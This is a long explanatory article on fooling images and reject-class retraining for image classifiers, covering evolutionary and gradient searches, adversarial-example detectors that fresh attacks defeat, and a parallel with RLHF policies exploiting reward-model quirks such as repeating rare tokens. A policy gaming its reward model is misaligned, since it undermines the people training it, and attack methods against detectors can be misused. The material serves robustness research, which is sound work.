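# Retraining image classifiers on their own fooling images, and the parallel with refreshing reward models

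## Background: fooling images, reject classes and reward models

A fooling image is a picture that an image classifier confidently labels as something people don't see in it, such as grey static labelled as a lion. Researchers make these images by search, repeatedly changing a picture and keeping the changes that raise the classifier's confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, named fooling images and tried to fix the problem by retraining the classifier to recognise them as a separate class. On handwritten digits, new searches kept finding fooling images through fifteen rounds of retraining, though on photographs one round made the search much harder. Developers of language models now follow a similar routine. They train a system to get high scores from a scoring network, then retrain the scoring network on the system's output. Both routines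 raise the question of whether retraining on errors found by search removes the underlying fault or only those errors.

### From scores to confidence

An image classifier is a neural network with a fixed list of classes. MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, has ten. The ImageNet challenge set, about 1.3 million photographs, has 1,000, among them several kinds of lizard and a great many breeds of dog. For every image the network computes one number per class, the class's score, which can be large or small, positive or negative. A last step, the softmax function, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

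pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here zᵢ is the score of class i, n is the number of classes and exp is the exponential function. The classifier's confidence in class i is pᵢ, and the class with the highest confidence becomes the label.

Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and lorry, and gives a photograph the scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the confidences are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. If a picture of static gets −8, −9 and −10, every score is ten points lower, but the classifier still labels it a cat with 66.5% confidence, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Softmax always divides all of the probability among the three classes, however poorly the input matches them.

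Confidence is high whenever the top score is far above the others. Raising the cat score from 2 to 8 brings the confidence to 99.9%, and so does leaving it at 2 and lowering the other two scores to −5 and −6. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) faced this problem when they generated images to show what a network had learned about each class. They maximised the raw class score because a search for high softmax probability can succeed just by lowering the other classes' scores.

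A softmax classifier has to pick a label for every image, but it can do so with low confidence. If it scored a thousand classes equally, each would get 0.1%, which would be a sensible answer to a picture that shows none of them. On ordinary photographs, confidence does help distinguish right labels from wrong ones. Nguyen and colleagues found that AlexNet, a widely used ImageNet classifier of the time, had a median confidence of 86.7% when its label was right and 33.7% when it was wrong. But its median confidence on their evolved fooling images was 88.1%, so a cut-off that kept most of the correctly labelled photographs would also have kept most of the fooling images.

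### Fooling images and adversarial examples

Fooling images are related to the better-known adversarial examples, which are real images changed slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and framed the search for these images as a minimisation problem. Given a photograph x that the network labels correctly and a chosen wrong label, the aim is to find the smallest change r that makes the network give x + r that wrong label, while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. The changes they found were so small that people could hardly see them. In one demonstration, AlexNet labelled a column of pictures correctly before the change and labelled them all as ostriches afterwards, although they still looked ordinary.

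A fooling image has no such original. The search starts from noise, a blank canvas or a simple pattern, and can move any distance from there. A person looking at the result sees static, stripes or scattered dots, not the recognizable object that remains in an adversarial example. The distinction is not always sharp, because some evolved images share a feature with their label, such as the red stitching on white in a picture that AlexNet labelled a baseball. A viewer who knows the label can pick out the feature, but nobody would guess the label from the image alone.

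Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, argue that fooling images expose a failure that is in some respects more serious than the one adversarial examples expose, because an adversarial example starts as a picture of something, while a fooling image may be almost empty. They also found that the problem persists in classifiers newer than AlexNet. Of the three classifiers they attacked, the most modern was the easiest to fool. It was a vision transformer, an image classifier built on the same type of network as today's language models.

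Retraining on fooling images differs from retraining on adversarially altered photos in how the images are labelled. Thakur, Ding and Li (2020), in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an altered picture of a dog can go back into the training set labelled as a dog, since it still shows one. None of the existing labels fits a fooling image, so it needs a new class, or possibly several if the images fall into distinct clusters.

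### Two ways to search

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a stock of pictures, picks one, changes it at random and passes the result to the classifier. The new picture replaces the best one so far if the classifier gives it a higher confidence. Nguyen and colleagues kept the best picture for each class and compared every new picture with all of them, so a picture derived from one lizard class's best could replace another's. Gupta and colleagues used a single picture, which starts out black. Their program sets one colour value of a randomly chosen pixel to a random level and keeps the change only if confidence in the target class goes up.

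Evolution requires only the classifier's confidences. How the images look depends heavily on how the program stores them. If it changes pixel values directly, the results look like static. If it instead changes a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small evolved network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, the results are regular patterns, often with symmetries and repeated motifs.

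Gradient ascent on the pixels needs access to the network's internals. In ordinary training, the images are fixed and a program works out how a small change in each of the network's weights would alter the error, then adjusts the weights. Gradient ascent holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead. It calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the output for the chosen class, moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Simonyan and colleagues added a penalty on large pixel values, and their pictures show recognisable pieces of the class, such as dog faces or the handles of cups. Nguyen and colleagues left the penalty out, started from the average ImageNet picture plus a trace of noise, and continued until the confidence reached 99.99%. Most of the results were unrecognisable, which is not very surprising because both searches reward only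 the classifier's output, not whether a person would recognise the class.

In the same month, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described the same fault under an older name in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A "rubbish class" example is an input that a person would place in none of the training categories, and it doesn't have to be found by search. They gave a digit classifier 10,000 images of random noise and counted an error whenever any digit got more than 50% confidence. The error rate was 98.35%, and the average confidence on those errors was 92.8%. When they replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, so that the confidences no longer had to add up to one, the error rate fell to 68%. The sum-to-one rule therefore accounts for only some of the errors.

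Goodfellow and colleagues tried to make images that a classifier would assign to a chosen class by moving a sample of noise one gradient step towards that class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a single attempt succeeded 75.3% of the time on average, but only 24.7% of the time for aeroplanes, the hardest class. They judged it unnecessary to evolve images over thousands of generations, except perhaps on ImageNet.

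### The reject class

The traditional protection against rubbish inputs, Goodfellow and colleagues note, is an extra output that stands for none of the above. Nguyen and colleagues turned this into a procedure that can run for as many rounds as one likes:

1. Train a classifier on the n real classes.
2. Search for images that this classifier assigns to those classes with high confidence.
3. Add the images to the training set under a new label, class n+1, which is the reject class.
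4. Train a new classifier, with n+1 outputs, on the enlarged set.
5. Search again, now against the new classifier, add whatever turns up to the same class n+1, and return to step 4.

Each cycle of searching, labelling and retraining is one round. The procedure never needs a class n+2, because an image that fools any of the successive classifiers can be added to class n+1 with the other fooling images.

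A reject class can take probability away from the other classes. The earlier picture, with scores of 8 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for lorry, was classified as a cat with 99.9% probability. If a fourth output, for rejection, gets a score of 9, it takes 73.1% of the probability and the cat falls to 26.9%. If it gets a score of 0, the cat stays at 99.8% and the new class has almost no effect. So the defence depends on whether the network gives a high reject score to fooling images that were not in its training set.

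Earlier work gave some reason to hope that retraining would help. Computer vision researchers had long used hard-negative mining: finding the examples a model handles badly, giving them more weight and training again. Szegedy and colleagues likened training on adversarial examples to this method and tried it. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it with newly generated ones, and mixed the pool into the training data of a small digit classifier. Its test error was below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a network of the same size that had only a standard penalty on large weights. However, this was an improvement on ordinary digits, which a classifier can make while remaining easy to fool.

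### Old images and fresh attacks

There are two ways to test a retrained classifier, and they can give opposite results. One is to show it fooling images found by searching against an earlier version and count how many it now rejects. These can be a separate batch from the images used in retraining. The other is a fresh attack, which runs a new search against the retrained classifier.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network until it made no errors on random noise, with no loss of accuracy on real images. They could fool it again by moving the noise one gradient step, computed on the retrained network.

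Thakur and colleagues measured the gap on CIFAR-10 using adversarial examples from DeepFool, a method that looks for the smallest change to an image that will make a network assign it to another class. They added 50,000 altered images to the training set, each with its correct label. The retrained network then classified 90.13% of a separate set of altered images correctly, close to its 92.02% on unaltered ones. But a fresh run of DeepFool against the retrained network succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as before retraining, so testing only on the old kind of altered image would have made the retraining look successful. They explain that the attack uses the gradients of whichever network it is run against, so it can find new adversarial examples for a new network.

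A fresh attack is the harder test, but its outcome depends on how much effort goes into it. Gupta and colleagues allowed their program 50,000 queries per class against the original classifiers and 150,000 against the retrained ones, because confidence was still climbing when the smaller budget ran out. If they had stopped at 50,000, the retrained classifiers would have looked safer than they were. When a search finds no fooling images, retraining may have removed them, or they may just take longer to find now or need a different kind of search.

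### Reward models and policies

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards goals that people can judge more easily than they can write down. People compare outputs and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any output a numerical score, and the system itself, called the policy, is then trained to produce outputs that score highly. In a chatbot, the policy is the language model and an output is its reply to a prompt. Like a classifier, the reward model returns a number for any input, including text quite unlike anything that people compared, and training the policy is in effect a search for high scores. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mentions policies that repeat rare tokens (words or fragments of words) because a quirk of the reward model scores them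 well, which is a fair textual counterpart to static labelled as a lion. However, RLHF changes the policy's weights rather than a single image, and developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, whereas a search for fooling images has no such limit. The remedy is still similar. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes it, developers can collect new human feedback, use it together with the updated language model to refine the reward model, and then improve the language model again.

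## The original experiment: fifteen rounds on digits and one on photographs

Nguyen and colleagues tested the reject class on two classifiers, a small one for handwritten digits and a much larger one for photographs. Both came with Caffe, a free software package. The digit classifier was a version of LeNet, an early image-recognition network. It was trained on MNIST's 60,000 training images and mislabelled 0.94% of new digits. The photograph classifier was a version of AlexNet. Its top label was wrong for 42.6% of new ImageNet photographs, close to the 40.7% that AlexNet's designers had reported.

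The way the search program draws its pictures probably has a lot to do with why retraining helped on photographs and not on digits.

### A search with one champion per class

The program was MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm. Most search algorithms look for a single best solution, but MAP-Elites divides the possibilities into cells and keeps the best solution it finds for each one (Mouret and Clune, 2015, *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*). An engineer could use it to look for the fastest robot at every combination of height and weight. For fooling images, the cells are the classifier's classes, ten for MNIST and 1,000 for ImageNet. The search starts from a batch of random pictures, and the best picture found so far for a class is that class's champion.

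Researchers usually measure the length of a search in generations, which are batches of new pictures. In Gupta and colleagues' reconstruction, a generation on ImageNet is 400 pictures, so 5,000 generations produce two million pictures, or 2,000 for each class.

Mouret and Clune use the term goal switching for cases where the best solution in one cell turns out to be a good starting point for another. They cite an experiment in which a shared search across cells found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did. Goal switching seems to have mattered less for fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues report that evolving images for one class at a time led to the same results, though it took more computing.

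### Pixels and pattern networks

A direct encoding is a list of pixel values, with 784 grey values for a picture the size of an MNIST digit or 196,608 numbers for a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels. The values start out random. When the program copies the list, each number has a 10% chance of changing, and this rate halves every 1,000 generations. Because the numbers change independently, nothing makes neighbouring pixels match, so the pictures look like static.

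With the other encoding, the program draws a picture by running a CPPN once for each pixel. In the fooling experiments, the CPPN took the pixel's position (x, y) and returned a shade of grey for digits or a hue, saturation and brightness for photographs.

Each node in a CPPN applies a simple function, such as a sine wave or a bell curve, which makes the pictures regular. Suppose x runs from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right edge, and a node computes the bell curve exp(−x²). It returns 0.78 at both x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, so a pattern that depends on x only through this node has matching left and right halves. A node that computes the sine of some multiple of y rises and falls as y increases, which draws horizontal stripes. Evolution chooses the functions and weights and adds nodes over time, so simple patterns come before complicated ones. A small change to one weight can move every stripe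 in the picture.

CPPNs can draw things that people recognise. On the website PicBreeder, visitors took the classifier's role in the fooling experiments by selecting pictures they liked, and the program bred the next generation from those. One of the results is a skull, which Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) study in detail in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. When Nguyen and colleagues gave AlexNet a set of PicBreeder pictures, its top label was often related to the name the breeder had chosen. The researchers had hoped that evolving CPPNs against a classifier would produce recognisable pictures too.

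### Confidence before any retraining

On MNIST, every run of the directly encoded search took fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognisable pictures that the network classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. CPPN pictures reached that level within a few generations. By generation 200, the median confidence was 99.99% with either encoding.

CPPN pictures that LeNet labelled as a 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those it labelled as a 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. Pictures for 3 and 8 often looked alike, perhaps because mirroring a 3 gives an 8. These features were enough to separate one digit from the others, so the search did not have to produce the rest of the digit. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the kind of model, since a classifier learns where the borders between classes lie but not which images are likely to occur.

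The network trained on ImageNet was harder to fool, especially with directly encoded pictures. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence in those pictures was 21.59%, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had a picture at 99% or more. CPPN pictures reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

The figure for static was low because the original search stopped too soon; AlexNet was just as vulnerable to static as to CPPN pictures. Gupta and colleagues repeated both searches on AlexNet with the original settings and got similar medians, 25.89% for direct encoding and 90.81% for CPPNs. When they allowed each search 50,000 pictures per class, direct encoding, which had previously used 8,000, reached 99.91% and CPPNs reached 99.15%.

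The CPPN search was less successful at fooling the network on cats and dogs than on other classes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned cats and dogs more thoroughly, because ImageNet has far more pictures of them than of most other things. Alternatively, the softmax function may be responsible, because a picture that scores well for one breed of spaniel tends to score well for the others too, and softmax then splits the confidence among them. In that case, the search's lower success is little evidence of whether the network has learned what a dog looks like.

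The variety of the fooling images may matter most for the retraining experiments. Within one run, related classes often ended up with related images, such as one design for three kinds of lizard, but separate runs produced different designs for the same lizards. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the same network can be fooled in many different ways for each class, so even a large sample of fooling images may leave out most of those ways.

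Researchers disagree about whether people can make sense of these pictures. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 of the CPPN pictures, each with AlexNet's label and a label borrowed from another picture. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement when people chose from all 48 labels. They matched AlexNet on about 10% of the pictures, where guessing would give 2%. In a new experiment, the wrong labels also fitted the picture's colours and shapes, for example "table lamp" and "missile" for a glowing orange curve that AlexNet labelled a volcano. Agreement then fell to 28.5%, where guessing would give 25%.

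A few of the fooling images do match their labels. Dujmović and colleagues mention a clearly recognizable chain-link fence. Retraining puts such images in the reject class, which teaches the network to reject a drawing of a fence. They seem to be a small minority, though, and people did no better than chance on 21 of the 48 images.

### Fifteen networks on digits

Nguyen and colleagues used only CPPN pictures for retraining. Each run of evolution against a digit classifier added 20 of them to the reject class, ten from the first generation, before evolution had done much to raise the classifier's confidence, and ten from the last. They wanted to include different types of image, and the early ones would show the network what CPPN pictures look like in general.

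The first batch had 6,000 fooling images from 300 runs, so that the reject class would be as large as each of the ten digit classes. Each later round added 1,000 more, up to network 15. Network 1 was the original classifier, so the fifteen searches involved fourteen retrainings. The final training set had 60,000 digit images and 19,000 fooling images. The fooling images made up 24% of the total, and there were about three times as many of them as of any one digit.

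*Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* lists the results for all fifteen networks. Each median in the last column summarises 300 pictures, one final picture per digit from each of 30 runs of a fresh attack. The fourth column is calculated from the published error rates.

| Network | Fooling images in training set | Error on real digits | Old fooling images missed (calculated) | Median confidence, fresh attack |
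|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.94% | – | 99.99% |
| 2 | 6,000 | 0.87% | 25 of 1,000 | 97.42% |
| 3 | 7,000 | 0.87% | 15 of 1,100 | 99.83% |
| 4 | 8,000 | 0.83% | 17 of 1,200 | 72.52% |
| 5 | 9,000 | 0.96% | 6 of 1,300 | 97.55% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.99% | 2 of 1,400 | 99.68% |
| 7 | 11,000 | 0.98% | 1 of 1,500 | 76.13% |
| 8 | 12,000 | 1.01% | 5 of 1,600 | 99.96% |
| 9 | 13,000 | 0.86% | 19 of 1,700 | 99.51% |
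| 10 | 14,000 | 0.94% | 5 of 1,800 | 99.48% |
| 11 | 15,000 | 0.93% | 2 of 1,900 | 98.62% |
| 12 | 16,000 | 0.98% | 0 of 2,000 | 99.97% |
| 13 | 17,000 | 0.90% | 1 of 2,100 | 99.93% |
| 14 | 18,000 | 0.96% | 2 of 2,200 | 99.15% |
| 15 | 19,000 | 0.95% | 2 of 2,300 | 99.15% |

The median was above 97% in twelve of the fourteen retrained networks and above 99% in nine. The medians show no downward trend, and the last five are all higher than the first one after retraining.

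The networks did learn to put fooling images in the new class. In each round, Nguyen and colleagues set some fooling images aside for testing, and they published one error rate for digits alone and another for digits and fooling images together. The difference in the number of mistakes gives the number of fooling images the network missed. Network 15 had an error rate of 0.79% on all 12,300 test images, or 97 mistakes. It made 95 of those on the 10,000 real digits, so it missed only about two of the 2,300 fooling images. Because the published rates are rounded, each count of missed images calculated this way could be off by about one.

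Yet a fresh attack of 200 generations reached a median of 99.15% against network 15. Doing well on the old images didn't even predict which networks would resist a little. Network 12 missed practically none of them but had the highest median of all the retrained networks, while network 4 missed 17 and had the lowest.

The only sign that retraining might be working is the two dips in the median, to 72.52% at network 4 and 76.13% at network 7. Both times it recovered as soon as the next 1,000 images were added, to 97.55% at network 5 and 99.96% at network 8. If the reject class had been gradually reducing the ways to fool the classifier, the low values should have lasted or become more frequent towards the end. Neither happened in the eight searches from network 8 onwards.

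Nguyen and colleagues give no reason for the dips. Chance is a plausible cause, because they trained one network per round, and networks trained on the same data can differ when their starting weights are random. The median could also exaggerate a modest change. If a network rejected nearly all the evolved images for four or five of the ten digits but was easy to fool on the rest, the median would fall between the two groups, and a change in one more digit could move it a long way. Results for each digit, or several networks per round, would settle this. Even at the lowest median, the network gave half of the pictures more than 72% confidence.

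Retraining barely changed the classifier's accuracy on real digits. Its error rate ranged from 0.83% to 1.01% and ended at 0.95%, one more mistake on the 10,000 test digits than the original network made.

The search in the digit experiment found unrecognisable pictures that the network classified with 99% confidence, so no stronger search is needed to show that such pictures exist. The experiment leaves open whether other forms of retraining would have worked, such as using a bigger network or adding 100,000 fooling images at once. LeNet is small, and each round after the first batch enlarged the training set by only about 1.5%.

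### One retraining on photographs

For ImageNet, the reject class became class 1,001. Nguyen and colleagues filled it with 9,000 CPPN pictures that they had evolved against AlexNet, and set another 2,000 aside for testing. They made the reject class about seven times the size of an ordinary ImageNet class, which has about 1,300 training images, to give the fooling images more weight in training. They report that without this imbalance, retraining did not prevent fooling, but they publish no figures for that version. Extra weight made no difference on MNIST.

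Fooling images made up only 0.7% of the photograph training set, compared with 24% for the last network trained on digits, so a larger share of fooling images can't be why retraining worked better on photographs.

The retrained network had the same 42.6% error on real photographs as the original. With the fooling images included, its error was 41.0%, as would be expected if it classified practically all of the 2,000 new test images correctly. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the CPPN class is easier than the others because its pictures are in a different style. So far the result resembles the one on digits, where the networks also recognised old fooling images almost without fail.

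The fresh attack, which again evolved images with CPPNs, reached a median confidence of only 11.7% against the retrained network, compared with 88.1% against the original. A rank test, which checks whether one set of values tends to be higher than another, gave a probability of less than 1 in 10,000 that a difference this large would arise by chance.

To find out what the network had learned, the researchers gave it 70 recognisable pictures from PicBreeder. These had not been evolved against a classifier, and the training set contained none like them. The network put 45 of them (64%) in the reject class, which can't be due to chance when there are 1,001 classes. It had learned to detect features that CPPN pictures share, whatever they show, which helps to explain why it was hard to evolve new ones that would fool the network.

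The same result shows a weakness in the defence. People had bred the PicBreeder pictures to look like something, so a classifier that had learned to reject only meaningless images should have let most of them through. This classifier seems to have learned to recognise the CPPN drawing technique instead. A search restricted to CPPNs can't easily avoid its signs, but a search that changes pixels directly doesn't produce them.

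Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the photograph classifier benefited more because CPPN pictures are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. This is plausible, since an MNIST digit is only a few smooth strokes on a plain background, 28 pixels across, and a CPPN can produce similar strokes much more easily than the fine, irregular texture of fur or grass. A detector for CPPN pictures can therefore reject nearly all of them without rejecting real photographs, which is harder to do with digits.

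They didn't test this explanation separately, and other differences between the two experiments could have contributed. AlexNet is far larger than LeNet, and the ImageNet pictures are in colour and much bigger than the digits. ImageNet also has a hundred times as many classes, which makes high confidence harder to reach because confidence is split among related classes.

### How much one failed search can show

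The photograph result is a failed attack, so its weight depends on how hard anyone tried to fool the retrained network.

The result on photographs comes from a single retrained network. If the digit experiment had stopped at network 4, it would have shown a fall from 99.99% to 72.52%, which the next network's result contradicted. The fall on photographs is much larger, but a second network trained the same way from different starting weights might still have given a different result. The rank test can't show how different, because it compares pictures, not networks. It shows only that this retrained network was harder to fool than the original.

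Computing time may be why the ImageNet experiment stopped after one round. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) report in the notes to their *Fooling Code* that a run on MNIST took about five minutes on an ordinary four-core computer, while a run on ImageNet took about four days on 128 cores. Each ImageNet run supplied 2,000 pictures for retraining, so the 11,000 pictures in the reject class required at least six runs. Training the new network took another ten days on a graphics card. Fourteen more retrainings at that rate would have needed a great deal of time on a large cluster.

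The length of the search is a second limitation. Nguyen and colleagues gave the fresh attack 5,000 generations, the same as before, so the comparison between the two networks is fair and shows that the retrained one is harder to fool. But its median of 11.7% may partly reflect the fixed length of the search. The original AlexNet's figure for static was also low, at 21.59%, until Gupta and colleagues extended the search and reached 99.91%. A longer CPPN search might have raised the retrained network's figure in the same way, or it might not have.

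The biggest gap in the testing is the type of attack. Only CPPN pictures went into the reject class, and Nguyen and colleagues report only CPPN attacks on the retrained networks, none with direct encoding or gradient ascent. Gradient ascent would have been an informative test and needed fairly little compute, since it works on one picture at a time and doesn't require a cluster. The PicBreeder result gives some reason to expect that it would have fooled the retrained networks, because a network that rejects pictures for looking like CPPN drawings has had no training on static.

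The photograph experiment shows that a reject class can generalise. A fresh CPPN attack was less successful than before, so the network hadn't simply memorised the 9,000 pictures. The experiment wasn't designed to test how far that protection extends beyond CPPN pictures.

### Images that fool several networks

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether a picture evolved to fool one network would fool another. For both digits and photographs, they trained two networks of the same design on the same data, but with different random starting weights. They then evolved pictures against each network and tested them on the other, using 300 pictures from each digit network and 1,000 from each photograph network.

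Both networks gave the same label to 64.4% of the ImageNet pictures and 46.0% of the MNIST ones. Both did so with at least 99% confidence for only 6.1% of the ImageNet pictures and 27.3% of the MNIST ones. When the labels agreed, the network that the picture had evolved against was nearly always more confident (96.6% of cases on ImageNet and 92.2% on MNIST). The pictures seem to combine features that any network learns from the data with features specific to the network under attack.

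The shared part was especially large for the digits 9, 6 and 2. Independent runs of evolution produced similar designs for these digits that fooled both networks.

These figures affect how to interpret tests on old fooling images. A retrained classifier is a new network, so it would give many of the old images a different label or a lower confidence even without a reject class. Any drop in confidence on those images after retraining therefore comes partly from changing networks. Isolating the effect of the reject class would require a comparison network, retrained from new starting weights on only the real images. A fresh attack on the retrained classifier doesn't have this problem.

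Fewer pictures carried over between networks of different designs. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the pictures evolved against GoogLeNet, a deeper and more accurate ImageNet classifier, and GoogLeNet gave the same label to 17.3% of those evolved against AlexNet. With a thousand classes, random agreement would be about 0.1%. David Berreby describes an informal version of the test in a 2015 article for the magazine Nautilus. Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, pointed a phone app that identifies objects at the wavy lines that AlexNet had labelled a starfish. The app, working from a photograph taken at an angle and in different light, also called them a starfish.

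If many fooling images are specific to one network, it might help to average the confidences of several networks. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with an ensemble of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet. After 4,000 generations, evolution had found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes. An average of 90% requires at least 70% from each network, since the other two can give at most 100%. The median average confidence over all classes was 65.2%.

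That is lower than the 88.11% for AlexNet alone, but the search was also a fifth shorter, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. CaffeNet is a slight variation on AlexNet, so the ensemble was less varied than one made of three distinct networks. None of the three networks had a reject class, so the experiment doesn't show whether an ensemble of retrained networks would have done better.

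## Later experiments with other networks and other ways of making the images

Later researchers have varied the original procedure's network, search, label and amount of retraining. Most ran a single round. The retrained networks usually did well on new images of the same kind as their training images. Their results against fresh attacks varied much more, depending mainly on how freely the attack could search.

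### A reject class on newer photograph classifiers

Gupta and colleagues came closest to repeating the ImageNet experiment. Besides AlexNet, they used the vision transformer and ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network. They gave each network a 1,001st class containing 10,000 of its own fooling images and held out another 2,000 as a check. They seem to have retrained separately for each of three searches: one that produces CPPN pictures, one that produces directly encoded static, and the one that changes single pixels on a black canvas. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes before and after retraining.

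| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN pictures | 90.81% → 83.97% | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.48% → 75.42% |
| Directly encoded static | 99.91% → 99.72% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 99.49% → 99.95% |
| Single pixels on black | 96.85% → 97.24% | 98.02% → 99.72% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

In the bottom row, the retrained networks received three times as many queries, so the results before and after retraining aren't directly comparable. In the other two rows, the search was the same length before and after retraining, and only one of the six medians fell by more than seven points.

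Nguyen and colleagues had reported that the median fell from 88.1% to 11.7% for AlexNet with CPPN pictures. When Gupta and colleagues tested the same combination, the median hardly moved, although their search was as long and their reject class slightly larger. The most likely reason is that Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole new network, whereas Gupta and colleagues changed only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. The reject score then has to be a weighted sum of features that the network had learned for telling photographs apart. A network that can change all its layers could develop new features for spotting CPPN pictures. Retraining the same network both ways would test this explanation. Until someone does, the good result on photographs comes from only one network, and retraining just the last layer doesn't reproduce it.

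The exception is ResNet-50 with static, where the search fooled the retrained network for 35.4% of the classes, down from 96.44% before retraining. Gupta and colleagues don't explain why. ResNet-50 was already the hardest of the three to fool with static, so its existing features may separate static from photographs well enough for a new last layer to use. However, the single-pixel search still reached 99.72% on a retrained ResNet-50.

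### A reject class for adversarial examples

Security researchers tried the same extra class on adversarial examples, which start from a real image. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse and colleagues (2017) credit Nguyen and colleagues with the idea but note that Nguyen's group had not evaluated it against attackers. Grosse's group trained a digit classifier on MNIST, made adversarial examples from its training images, and trained a second network with those examples as an eleventh class. A third of each training batch was adversarial. They then ran a new attack directly on the second network.

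The experiments used two attacks. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel once, by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the network's error. The saliency-map attack changes a few pixels, one at a time, choosing those with the most influence on the label. The retrained network put at least 99.78% of the gradient-sign images in the reject class. It rejected 83.76% of the saliency-map images and mislabelled 16.22%. Accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

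Protection against one attack did not always carry over to the other. A network trained to reject saliency-map images also caught 96.6% of gradient-sign images at a medium strength, but one trained only on gradient-sign images mislabelled 90.37% of saliency-map images. How well the defence worked also depended on the data. When the task was to recognise malware in a collection of Android apps, the gradient-sign attack still succeeded about 92% of the time after retraining. Retraining did not stop the saliency-map attack either, though the attack had to change up to 5.8 features per app instead of 2.3.

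The digit results looked strong until Carlini and Wagner (2017) repeated the experiment for *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They confirmed that the reject class catches nearly all images from the two simple attacks. Then they used their own attack, which searches over many steps for an altered image x′ close to the original x by minimising

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( max{zᵢ : i ≠ t} − z_t , −κ )

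Here t is the class the attacker wants, z_t is its score, and zᵢ is the score of any other class. The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as z_t rises relative to the highest other score, until z_t leads by κ. The constant c balances the two terms. A reject class adds one more score that z_t has to exceed. If the wanted class has a score of 5, the best other digit 3 and the reject class 9, then ℓ is 4, and the search keeps changing pixels until the reject score is no longer the highest. The attacker can therefore use the same method, but needs access to the retrained network.

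Carlini and Wagner filled the reject class with images from this stronger attack. The retrained network detected 98.5% of new images made against the original network, but a fresh attack on the retrained network succeeded every time. The defence increased the average distortion in the attacker's images by about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. An attacker without access to the defended network could instead make images against a substitute trained in the same way on different data, and these fooled the defended network 98% of the time.

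On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the reject class did poorly even on old fooling images. To catch 70% of them, it also had to reject 40% of the ordinary photographs.

The same paper covers a variant by Gong and colleagues that leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a separate network to detect adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner combined the two networks into a single function with one extra output, which exceeds all the others whenever the detector flags an image. An attacker who can query both networks can therefore treat the detector much like a reject class. They ran their usual attack on the combined function and again succeeded every time.

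These results apply only partly to fooling images. An adversarial example lies very close to a photograph that the network must accept, which leaves little room for a reject class between them. A fooling image can be nothing like a photograph, so a network could in principle reject it without doing worse on real images. But a search for fooling images doesn't have to stay near any original, so it has far more pictures to choose from.

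### Retraining with the original labels

Thakur and colleagues kept the original label of each altered photograph, so their experiments test retraining without a reject class. Their result for DeepFool also held for the Carlini-Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10, the retrained network correctly classified 90.8% of a separate set of Carlini-Wagner images, but running the attack again on that network fooled it 99% of the time. Both attacks also had a 99% success rate on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

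Retraining did reduce fooling by two weaker attacks. The success rate of the fast gradient sign method fell from 92.82% to 44.72% on CIFAR-10. The other attack uses a generator, a network that produces one fixed pattern to add to every photograph. Its success rate fell from 82% to 13% when the training set included 50,000 altered images, and to 26% with 9,000. On TinyImageNet it fell from 92% to 22%.

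Thakur and colleagues conclude that attacks survive retraining if they can use the new network's gradients, and that networks are otherwise easy to defend. The experiments by Gupta and colleagues count against the second claim, because their searches fooled retrained classifiers using only the network's confidences. A better explanation for the 13% may be that a single pattern used for every photograph is easy to learn. Thakur and colleagues also say that the gradient-sign attack did better than the generator because it had the new network's gradients, which suggests that they may not have retrained the generator on that network.

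### Images between photographs and noise

In *AdvFoolGen* (Ding, Thakur and Li, 2020), the same three researchers built a generator whose output is harder to learn. It takes a photograph with a layer of random noise and produces a distorted version. It is trained to make images that stay fairly close to the photograph, look real to a second network, and push the classifier towards the two classes it had ranked least likely. The results keep some of the original's colours and shapes, but the distortion is obvious. They fall between adversarial examples and fooling images, so the right label is debatable.

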